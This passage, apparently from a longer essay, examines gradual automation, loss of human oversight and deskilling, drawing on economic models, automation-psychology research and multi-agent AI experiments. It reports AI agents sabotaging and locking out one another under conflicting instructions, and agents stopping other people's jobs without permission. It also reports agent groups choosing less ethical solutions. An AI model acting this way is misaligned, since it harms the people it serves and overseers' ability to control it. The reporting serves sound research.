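In Ide and Talamàs's model, firms can use AI agents as workers under a human solver, as solvers for human workers, or alone. The first two arrangements resemble the early stages of Critch's two stories about the production web. Basic AI takes over routine work and moves people toward solving problems, while advanced AI sends some human solvers back to routine work. No firm in the model puts AI at both levels, because every AI agent has the same knowledge and an AI supervisor could never help an AI worker. A real firm can use a stronger system to supervise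 cheaper ones. The model does include production without people, since Ide and Talamàs assume there are more AI agents than people can work with, and the rest work alone.

In this model, total output is higher when AI can work on its own than when it can only give advice. A country that restricts AI to advising people therefore gives up some output, which is a simple form of the competitive pressure that Christiano and Critch worried about. However, the model assumes that agents always know when they are stuck. It leaves out agents that settle a claim wrongly and never ask for help, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the extra output would only look good.

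### Pressure on the last human step

Speed gives firms another reason to automate the steps people still do. Suppose AI agents do nine steps of an insurance claim in a minute each and a human review takes a day. Making the nine steps twice as fast saves four and a half minutes. Automating the review, if it also then takes a minute, cuts the total time from about a day to ten minutes. Much of that day is probably queueing, which the insurer could reduce by hiring more reviewers, but a careful reviewer might still need an hour.

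Replacing people one role at a time seems to put the most pressure on those who remain. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes a general version of this argument. Automating work gets cheaper as computing does, but the cost of checking it depends on human time, so it eventually becomes profitable for firms to use work that nobody has verified. The paper calls today's arrangement, with a human in the loop, "dynamically unstable". This arrangement also depletes the supply of checkers, because people learn to check by doing the junior work that firms automate early, and experts help train their replacements when they write down what they know.

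*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn unwritten skills by working beside an expert. If automation means the best experts need fewer novices, some novices will learn from worse experts instead, and good practice will spread more slowly. This can happen even if total junior employment stays the same, so counting junior jobs may not reveal the damage. The effect reverses if automation saves so much supervision time that the best experts take on more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the pessimistic case better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced novices go.

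The counter-argument is that a bottleneck makes the people in it more valuable. The economist David Autor, quoted in the review *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), argues that making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster raises the value of the steps people still do. If nine steps each go right 99% of the time, a person's mistake at the tenth spoils work that was otherwise very likely to be good. Gans and Goldfarb find that workers' income can rise under partial automation for this reason, and that forecasts which add up the tasks exposed to AI will overstate how many people lose their jobs. There is some evidence that people do the remaining work better. *Automation Enables Specialization* found in a field experiment with supermarket cashiers that automating part of their job led them to put more effort into the rest.

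The two arguments are compatible. A bottleneck raises the value of doing the step well, whoever does it, so it protects a person's job only while machines do the step noticeably worse. Suppose the insurer replaces a reviewer who is right 99% of the time with an agent that is right 90% of the time. It loses about 9% of its good results and saves a day on every claim, which is probably worthwhile for cracked phone screens but not for house fires. If the reviewer's pay rises, replacing them becomes more attractive. Where a person stays at the bottleneck for long, it will often be because the law, the insurer's liability or its customers require it.

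An insurer that automates the whole department at once has no last human step, so this pressure never builds up. It gets the ten-minute cycle immediately, and its rivals have to respond. An insurer that automates one role at a time may eventually automate the whole department too, but until then a person still reviews the claims and may notice problems.

Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), who work at the bank Santander's AI lab, propose a way to track how small steps toward automation add up in *When Not to Automate*. They score each role for risks such as lost know-how before a firm automates it, then add up the results across a process. The firm gets a warning about "automation debt" if machines do at least 80% of the work, measured by time, unless a regulator requires a human at some step. In their example, a five-step loan process triggers the warning when all five steps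 run automatically, but not when underwriting, a fifth of the work, keeps a human supervisor required by regulation.

The exemption makes some sense, because competition can't easily remove a step that the law protects. But the formula counts a person's presence even if she can no longer judge a loan. The lab also set the weights and thresholds by internal consensus rather than from data on which firms failed. The proposal's expiry dates are more useful. If a role passes today but its risk score is projected to cross the limit in three years, the firm may automate it only on condition that it reconsiders by then.

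### How long people could still take the work back

A simple model shows how delays add up. Call an organization's original human capacity 1, and suppose it loses a fraction r of what remains each year. If it needs at least M to rebuild, it can recover only if

(1 − r)^(years to notice + years to decide) ≥ M.

In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Subramanyam Sahoo assumes values for r: institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year when they delegate all their decisions to AI, and another 9% when they leave their skills unused. Suppose, for illustration, that an organization needs half its original capacity to recover. Its capacity falls to half in about 7.3 years at 9% a year, and in about 3.7 years at the combined 17%. If it takes two years to decide what to do, it has to notice the problem within 5.3 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at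 the faster one. If it takes three years to notice and two to decide, it would act with 62% of its capacity left at the slower rate, but only 39% at the faster one.

Sahoo's sources don't support the rates. He cites Argote and Miron-Spektor's article *Organizational Learning* for the finding that organizations lose 5–15% of their knowledge when they outsource work, but its abstract describes a theoretical framework and mentions no such measurement. For the loss of complex skills at 10–20% a month, he cites *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory* (Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown, 2009), which is about short-term memory and argues that it doesn't fade simply because time passes. A loss of 10–20% a month would also compound to 72–93% a year, but Sahoo "scales" it, together with another monthly figure, to 8–12%. His check against US budgets is also unreliable, because he puts spending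 on prevention in 2007 at both $150 billion and 86% of all federal spending, which was about $2.7 trillion.

The 9% and 17% are therefore only assumptions. Sahoo also tries total losses of 5% and 30% a year, which would halve capacity in about 13.5 and 1.9 years respectively. At 30%, an organization that needs two years to decide is too late even if it notices the loss on the first day. Capacity in his equation can never rise, so any steady loss will eventually cross any threshold. This undercuts his view that the result is robust because he finds a point of no return in every scenario, after 8 to 50 years.

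The model is still useful for asking what the unit of automation could change.

| Quantity | Likely effect of automating a larger unit | Time left to correct course |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the start | Drops at once if the staff leave together and the firm can't rehire them | Shorter |
| Yearly loss | Higher, because nobody practices the work | Shorter |
| Minimum needed to recover | Probably higher, because a whole department has to restart together | Shorter |
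| Delay in noticing | Longer if no staff see the work; shorter if the size of the step prompts the board to arrange tests | Either |
| Delay in deciding | Shorter if there is one decision to reverse; longer if AI systems also manage the firm | Either |

Most of these effects favor small steps, but when people start to worry also matters. Suppose one insurer replaces all forty claims handlers at once and another replaces four at the start of each year. At Sahoo's rates, and assuming the extra 9% loss begins only when nobody does the work any more, the first insurer falls to half its capacity after 3.7 years and the second after about 10.7. But the second insurer's last four handlers leave at the start of the tenth year, only 1.7 years before its capacity halves. If each board begins a two-year debate on the day its last handler leaves, only the first insurer will act before it reaches that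 point.

In the same equation, capacity falls much more slowly if some people keep doing the work. An insurer that automated thirty of its forty jobs and kept ten handlers working would lose 6% of its capacity a year, halving it in about 11 years.

The discussion so far treats the minimum as a sharp threshold, but whether there is one depends on how people relearn. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, assume that people relearn faster when they have more skill left and do more of the work themselves. In their simulations, human capability fell to 59% when AI was 85% as capable as an expert, and to 16% when AI was 90% as capable. The collapse came earlier when AI covered a broader range of tasks, which is the closest any of these models comes to a direct effect of the size of the automated unit. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI preserved much of the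 skill.

Park and colleagues call the collapse nearly irreversible, but their equation makes recovery easier than that suggests. If people stop delegating altogether, going from no skill to 80% of full skill takes only a little over four times as long as going from half to 80%. It would be harder to keep the AI switched off for that long while rivals go on using theirs. Park and colleagues set the rate of forgetting from a single measurement in each of four fields, and they acknowledge that this leaves no data to test the fit.

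*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) also derives a threshold below which reducing AI use won't restore skills, although retraining or protected practice can. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) accepts that people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, but argues that someone who suddenly has to take over won't have time to relearn it. Deskilling is therefore most dangerous, on this view, in work that can't stop while people retrain.

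None of these equations can give a date for a real organization. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that there is no agreed scale for AI capability or for people's control over AI. An insurer's capacity isn't really one number either, since thirty people who can assess water damage can't help with a disputed death claim if nobody remembers how to handle one.

### How long AI would still need people

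AI systems depend on people to mine ore, run chip factories and repair power lines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss when that will end. Cotra calls AI "self-sufficient" if it could keep growing its population after every human had died. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach that point within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty.

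Lee has seen robots spread slowly even where they work. He once saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to go everywhere, but six years later they still weren't everywhere, though their maker had grown a lot. He expects humanoid robots to have similar trouble with repairs and cost, and doubts that their hands are nearly good enough. He also thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the semiconductor factories if everyone in the industry vanished, because so much of the knowledge isn't in textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that knowledge because it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

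*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) gives some theoretical support for a long tail of human work. In its model, even an economy that ends up fully automated gets there slowly, with labor's share of tasks falling as a power law. For example, if the share halves each time the elapsed time doubles, a share of 10% after ten years would fall to 5% after twenty and 2.5% after forty.

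However, AI could depend on people without having to follow their instructions. Cotra describes a weaker milestone at which unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces and AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks such a society would need tens of millions of people, not the thousands Cotra suggests, but could be possible a decade or more before robots can replace them. This would be organization-level automation in which humans still do the work AI assigns them.

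In the O-ring model, a worker whose step is essential can stop everything by refusing to do it. This gives her leverage only if nobody else can take her place, and a person who follows instructions through an earpiece is easy to replace, so the workers would have to refuse together. Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with such an arrangement, and tens of millions of them could bring it to a halt. But if AI also ran the farms, the power grid and the shops, they would have to agree on a strike that cut off their own food and electricity.

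## Experiments and field studies on people who supervise automation

For decades, psychologists have studied people, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, who watch a machine do what used to be their job and have to step in when it goes wrong. Far more people do this kind of work than take instructions from AI through an earpiece, which is still rare.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing the work. Designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, and then rely on people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Nobody can keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so an alarm has to detect faults, and somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, and the operator needs them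 when something has already gone wrong. The first supervisors manage because they used to do the job by hand, but Bainbridge doubted that later ones without that experience would have the same skills.

### Losing track of the work

Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that was losing power in one engine over the Pacific. The autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilots didn't realize how serious the problem was until the autopilot stopped compensating and the plane fell thousands of feet. In Detroit in 1987, the crew of a Northwest Airlines jet tried to take off with the flaps in the wrong position. They were relying on an automatic warning to alert them, but it had failed, and only one person on board survived the crash.

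Psychologists call people in this position "out of the loop", because they no longer act on the process and so lose track of its state. In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and a colleague automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and then made the program fail. People who had a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do. The amount of that grasp they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program was working.

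Kaber and Endsley tested finer differences in automation with thirty students. Colored boxes moved toward the center of a screen, and the students earned points for clearing them and lost points for any that reached it. There were too many boxes to clear, so the students also needed a strategy. The researchers divided monitoring, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out between student and computer in ten ways, from fully manual to fully automatic. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the screen froze at random moments while the researchers asked what was happening and what would happen next.

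Students dealt with the most boxes when they made the decisions and the computer helped carry them out, and with fewer when the computer also helped devise the strategy. Lining up tasks in advance for the computer to carry out was also one of the most productive arrangements while everything worked. But Endsley reported in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, that people using this arrangement were slowest to recover from a failure.

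The delays lasted seconds, which matters in a cockpit but not in a claims department. The reason for them might still apply to the insurer. A handler who approves fifty payments at once knows less about each than one who decided them individually, and may need hours to work out which were wrong.

### The lumberjack effect

Psychologists call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. Christopher Wickens, Linda Onnasch and colleagues defend it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They had tested it in 2014 by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" of the title).

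The experiments used machines too different to place on a common scale, so the researchers ranked the systems within each experiment. Working by hand ranked lowest. They divided the work into four stages, which were gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later one. For example, a hospital program that flags abnormal symptoms would rank below one that suggests a diagnosis, which would rank below one that recommends a treatment. The researchers also ranked the systems by people's results with them, counting two systems as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated how closely the two rankings matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

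While the automation worked, performance rose with the degree of automation (average correlation 0.51 across 16 experiments). When it failed and people had to take over, performance fell as the degree of automation rose (average correlation −0.34 across nine experiments). Awareness of the situation also tended to fall, though less consistently. It declined in five of eleven experiments, showed no difference in four and improved in two.

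The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments where the more automated system recommended or chose an action as well as analyzing the situation. The correlation was 0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a failure. The −0.90 figure is much less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and both came from members of the team that pooled the results.

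If such a threshold exists, an insurer could cross it without replacing anybody. A claims handler who gets a damage estimate from a machine still has to decide what to pay. Once the machine also proposes the payment, she only has to agree, and may stop thinking about the claim. In that case, much of the loss of oversight would happen within individual jobs, before the insurer automates a department.

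These correlations show the direction of the effect but little about its size. An insurer couldn't use them to estimate whether a more automated department would take twice as long to recover from a mistake or only slightly longer. The researchers also found no safe middle level of automation, below which it improves normal work without making people perform worse when it fails. In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students.

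### Trained crews in a nuclear control room

Experienced professionals might do better. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerized system. Their awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, and they did no worse after a failure. The lumberjack effect predicts that workload falls as automation increases, but theirs didn't. Jamieson and Skraaning had argued earlier that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so experimental data may be of little use for predicting how people will perform in complex systems.

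Wickens and colleagues replied with five objections. The most important is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the system that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. It would not be surprising if a tool for handling faults helped people handle one. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the tool itself disappears or gives bad advice.

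They also objected to the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings were. An operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. It had only eight crews, which may be too few to detect a real difference. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts.

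Real trouble often starts outside the automation, when it meets a situation its designers didn't foresee, so the first objection is weaker than it sounds. But it matters for slow failure. An insurer's equivalent of the broken valve would be a flood that brings in ten thousand claims, and its AI agents might well help staff cope with that. The accounts of slow failure describe agents that misjudge the claims while appearing to work, which Jamieson and Skraaning did not test. The small number of crews is also a serious problem, since finding no difference among eight crews is weak evidence that none exists.

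Their results still give some reason to doubt that people always supervise machines badly. Wickens and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effect holds in complex workplaces. Research on drivers who supervise partly automated cars is also inconsistent. Vasta and Biondi, in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025), note that some studies found that the drivers' mental workload was unsuitable, while others found it about the same as in ordinary driving.

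Accident records do show that even experienced crews can lose track of what is happening. In 2019, Valerie Gawron listed 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, and the crew had lost track in more than half of them. But such a list leaves out the flights on which a crew noticed the problem in time, so it can't show how often crews lose track.

### Losing the skill to take over

People who notice a problem can do little about it if they can no longer do the work. Bainbridge expected operators' physical skills to lose their finer points first, such as timing. When out-of-practice operators take over, the process may swing above and below its target, and they can't easily tell whether the fault is theirs or the plant's. She also expected operators to find it harder to recall how the process behaves when they don't use that knowledge.

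For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off more and more of the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the plane reasonably well, even if they said they rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

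Bainbridge seems to have been too pessimistic about hand skills, at least for these pilots, but closer to the truth about knowledge. That is bad news for offices, where almost all the skill lies in knowledge. A claims handler who returns to handling claims after two years of supervising agents will still know how to fill in the form, but she may no longer think to ask why a kitchen fire damaged the garage.

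Doctors who use AI may lose skill within months. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

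The study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. The clinics did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried in the second. The patients in the second period may also have had fewer adenomas. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than the same clinics had without AI in the first period, even though AI normally helps doctors find more. The loss of skill could be much smaller than six percentage points, and the study doesn't rule out that there was none.

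Randomized trials avoid this problem, though they usually cover a much shorter time. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz right after the tasks, those given the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, or working out why code fails, which is much of the work of supervising a coding agent.

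Engineers who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write all the code. But the engineers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious and would have learned more anyway. The quiz was also given on the same day, so it didn't measure what either group would know after a year of work.

The pilots and doctors had learned their jobs before automation was introduced, while the engineers were trying to learn with it already available. If the engineers' results hold over longer periods, an insurer's second generation of supervisors could be weaker than its first, even if nobody in the first forgets anything. In the recovery-time model, such an insurer would lose capacity every time an experienced handler retired, even though its training records would look fine.

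### Staying in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If that isn't possible, they need a simulator. A simple one is enough to teach how a process normally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence in situations the instructions don't cover.

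Operators may be keener on manual control than their managers are. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

To stay in practice, an insurer's claims handlers would have to decide claims from the file. A handler who sees the agent's proposed payment first is checking an answer, and the coding trial gives some reason to think that people can finish a task with AI and learn little from it. The insurer could withhold some claims from the agents and let the handlers settle them, which would also give it human results to compare with the agents' work. This costs money every week and will look most wasteful when the agents have gone longest without an obvious mistake. That is also when the handlers have had the least practice at dealing with mistakes, and Bainbridge thought the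 most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

She also proposed that if people have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. The competitive pressure to speed up the last human step works against this.

### From one job to a department

Nearly all of these studies vary how much of one person's job a machine does, so applying them to teams or whole organizations is an inference. Applying results from cockpits to offices is also an inference. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers on people who work with automation to see what they imply for business processes. Most of that research concerns people controlling complex technical systems, often in emergencies. Vu and colleagues warn that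 the findings can't be directly applied to office work, but they consider skill loss one of the more plausible parallels.

A pilot may have only seconds to take over from automation, but an office usually has more time. An insurer, for example, can stop paying claims for a day or two while it looks into a problem. More time doesn't always help, however. Vu and colleagues report that people can take longer to resume control when they feel no pressure or are busy with other tasks. Some people may also intervene more often than they should when a machine is much better than they are, because they feel that they contribute too little.

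Experiments with drones come somewhat closer to team-level automation, because one person supervises several machines at once. In one that Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell published in 2007, operators tended to do worse with a highly automated system, which acted unless they objected, than with less automated ones, particularly when plans had to change often. Only three people were tested at each level of automation, so the difference could well have been due to chance. The drones also did similar work side by side, whereas agents in a claims department would depend on one another's results.

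A larger automated unit would probably make faults harder to notice because one person sees less of the work. Suppose a department of agents settles 1,000 claims a day and wrongly refuses one in 200, and its manager reads 20 files a day chosen at random. The agents wrongly refuse about five people a day, but she sees one of these cases only every ten working days on average. If she recognizes half of the ones she sees, she finds one about every four weeks, in which time the agents wrongly refuse about a hundred people. One bad file a month looks like an isolated mistake. She could find more by reading only refusals, or by having another AI system pick out suspicious files, though somebody would then have to check that system, as with Bainbridge's alarms.

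Colleagues can catch some of one another's errors, but Bainbridge noted that when an unsure operator calls a supervisor, the supervisor will be no help if he hasn't kept up his own skills either. This is more likely in a fully automated department, where everyone who might answer the call falls out of practice together.

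## Experiments with AI teams and AI-run businesses

An insurer comes under pressure to automate a job, a department or the whole company only when AI can do that much work about as well as people, or cheaply enough that using it is profitable even if the work is worse. By December 2026, AI matched professionals on a large minority of freelance projects, and teams of AI agents could finish very large projects if a computer could check the results, but new businesses run by AI still lost money.

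### Single projects

The Remote Labor Index, by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Each project includes the client's brief and files, along with the finished work of a paid professional. The projects include architecture, video, audio, product design and data analysis. An agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

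The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from November 2026, reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A project is only part of a job. A freelancer also has to find clients and work out what those clients really want, and a claims handler has to process thousands of files and learn from them. The index therefore measures how many projects AI can do well, and is much weaker evidence of whether AI could do the whole job.

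Buyers also can't easily tell in advance which projects AI will do well. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed at projects that take people longer. Agents finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. Somebody therefore has to check the results, and checking is hard to automate. When the Center tried an AI judge calibrated on older models, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which a judge could discover only by opening the model.

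The cost of checking AI's work partly determines when AI becomes competitive. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $150 and a careful check costs $50. A buyer who tries AI first, and hires the freelancer whenever it fails, will pay $705 on average at a success rate of 15.8%, but $552 at 41.3%. The success rate rose that much in a few months, which made trying AI first cheaper than going straight to the freelancer. If the check costs $100, the average at the higher success rate is $602 and the saving disappears. Buyers under pressure to cut costs would then have a reason to check less carefully.

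### A thousand agents and one theorem

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in 1995. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One researcher had directed dozens of AI agents for 11 days, and the agents wrote 13 million lines. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run two months later, in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours, with no researcher directing them.

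One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. The lead was told to split the problem into parts and assign them, and the helpers were told to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database. They submitted their proofs to a shared repository, where a program graded them. Separate safety software checked every command before it ran and reviewed what the agents had done.

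People had already made many of the important decisions. They chose the theorem and gave the agents 60 statements to prove, the theorem itself and 59 milestones toward it. They also supplied the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results from the first run. The plan for that first run closely followed Wiles's proof, as Anthropic noted, so the agents were on a route that mathematicians knew would work.

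In early attempts at the September proof, agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The researchers solved this by moving the agents to a platform that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on and showed which were ready to prove. By November, Martin and his coauthors no longer needed the platform and could give the agents only general-purpose tools.

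Formal proof suits a large team because Lean catches bad work before anyone builds on it. In the O-ring model, one bad step can ruin the whole product. If each of the 60 statements had a 95% chance of a correct proof and nobody checked, all 60 would be right less than 5% of the time. Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, so an agent can try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the September proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved. To trust it, a mathematician doesn't have to read the 13 million lines, but does have to confirm that the theorem and its definitions mean what they should, which Lean can't check.

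Software can have similar advantages. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler cost $20,000 to produce and is 100,000 lines long. People can test it by using it to compile the core of the Linux operating system, which it does successfully.

An insurer could use a program to check some of a claims department's work, such as whether a policy was in force on the day of a fire, but not whether a refusal was fair. AI teams are therefore most competitive at the work that is easiest to oversee, and an insurer that trusts them because of their record on that work could easily trust them too much with the rest.

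### Agents that depend on one another

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that AI agents did much worse when they had to rely on each other. They did well at searching 15 software projects for security flaws, where something one agent missed didn't spoil another's work. A group of 45 agents found 266 flaws. In the code that both this group and agents working separately had searched, the two found flaws at a similar rate for the computing they used.

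The researchers then asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Some groups organized themselves, others had set roles, and others took assignments from a "CEO" agent. The structure made little difference, and all the games were bad, whichever model the agents ran on. Agents running on older models made conflicting changes that nobody combined. Agents on two newer models mostly avoided conflicts by staying out of one another's files. Only agents on the newest model, Claude Sonnet 5, shared files and still got most of their changes accepted.

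Copies of the same model also tend to do the same thing. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their branch of the project. In another experiment, agents sharing a job queue all tried to get ahead by repeating their requests, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Forty copies of one agent may all make the same mistake on a difficult claim, so a supervisor would miss the warning that disagreement among forty human claims handlers can provide. Anthropic expects more variety in practice, since agents will run on different models and know different things.

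Groups of agents often failed to use what one member knew. In tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four supported the wrong choice, and the facts known to only one agent supported the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, but groups using most models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. Groups using the most capable model, Claude Mythos 5, did so about 85% of the time. Human committees make the same mistake, but it is worrying in a department that relies on one agent to raise an alarm.

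Agents with incompatible instructions behaved worst. The researchers told three agents each to rewrite the same program in a different language, without telling them about one another. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. Almost all the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, and agents sometimes apologized and asked a person to decide. More capable agents could also lock the others out faster, and often did so before reaching a truce.

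Anthropic found that, in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software team, groups of agents with different roles and a common goal produced more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did. A company that judged the agents only by their results would therefore prefer the group.

### One agent for everyone or one for each person

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested different arrangements of AI agents in 77 scenarios they created, in which several people wanted something from the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. The researchers also tried separate agents that couldn't send messages. They usually ran each scenario 20 times in each arrangement, using up to five models.

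The scenarios came from four environments. Researchers shared an overnight budget for AI computing that was too small for all their jobs. Programmers had to get corrections into a shared project before a deadline. Urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving another patient's. Groups of friends or travelers ordered food or booked a place to stay, and one member had a particular request. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, except in the last row, which covers all the models tested there.

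| Shared resource and measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each | What helped separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Code deadline: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority and dropping the last item |
| Clinic, with facts spread over several calls: both patients booked | 85% | 70% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |
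| Group order or booking: request honored | About twice as often | About half as often | Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages |

The gap between a coordinator and separate agents differed a lot between models. At the clinic, GPT-5.6 Sol booked both patients 93% of the time as a coordinator and 57% of the time as separate agents. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the gap shrank to four points. Opus 5's gap was still 12 points under the same condition, so scattered information wasn't its main problem. When the facts were scattered and its agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. The agents often booked a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment.

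Letting separate agents message each other didn't always help. In the computing budget task, they achieved almost nothing without messages (7% for Opus 5). In the clinic task, where they could also read shared notes, agents running on four of the five models did as well or better without messages.

Larger groups had more trouble getting anyone to act. As the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba instead acted too freely, stopping or cutting back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. Runs with such interference usually scored higher.

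In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases it hadn't yet seen the message. Putting one agent in charge of checkout made almost no difference, but requiring the agent to read its messages first helped. When the researchers reran orders on which Opus 5 agents had failed, 73% succeeded with this rule, compared with 46% without it.

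Separate agents could beat the coordinator when given the right help. In the clinic, new instructions raised Opus 5's success from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. Teams with a lead beat the coordinator at sharing the computing budget among four or eight people, but not sixteen. These comparisons favor the teams, because the coordinators didn't get the same extra help. The researchers also wrote each fix after studying what had gone wrong, and a fix for one environment didn't necessarily work in another.

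*Worse Together* measures how well agents did the work, but not how well people could oversee them. No person supervised either arrangement, and nobody tested how quickly people could find a mistake or take over. The experiment also differs from the argument about slow failure, in which an insurer changes how much of the work its staff still do. Paliskara and colleagues changed how many people each agent served, and AI did all the work in both cases.

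The results suggest that a board looking only at performance would replace a team of agents with one. If a single agent handles a claim better than separate agents for damage, fraud and payment, the insurer has a reason to merge them, and an auditor loses the messages between them. This is the opaque design that Clarke thought competition might favor. But the successful remedies show that an insurer could often keep the agents separate and still get good results by giving them clear priorities and firm rules, which an auditor can also read.

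### Businesses run by AI

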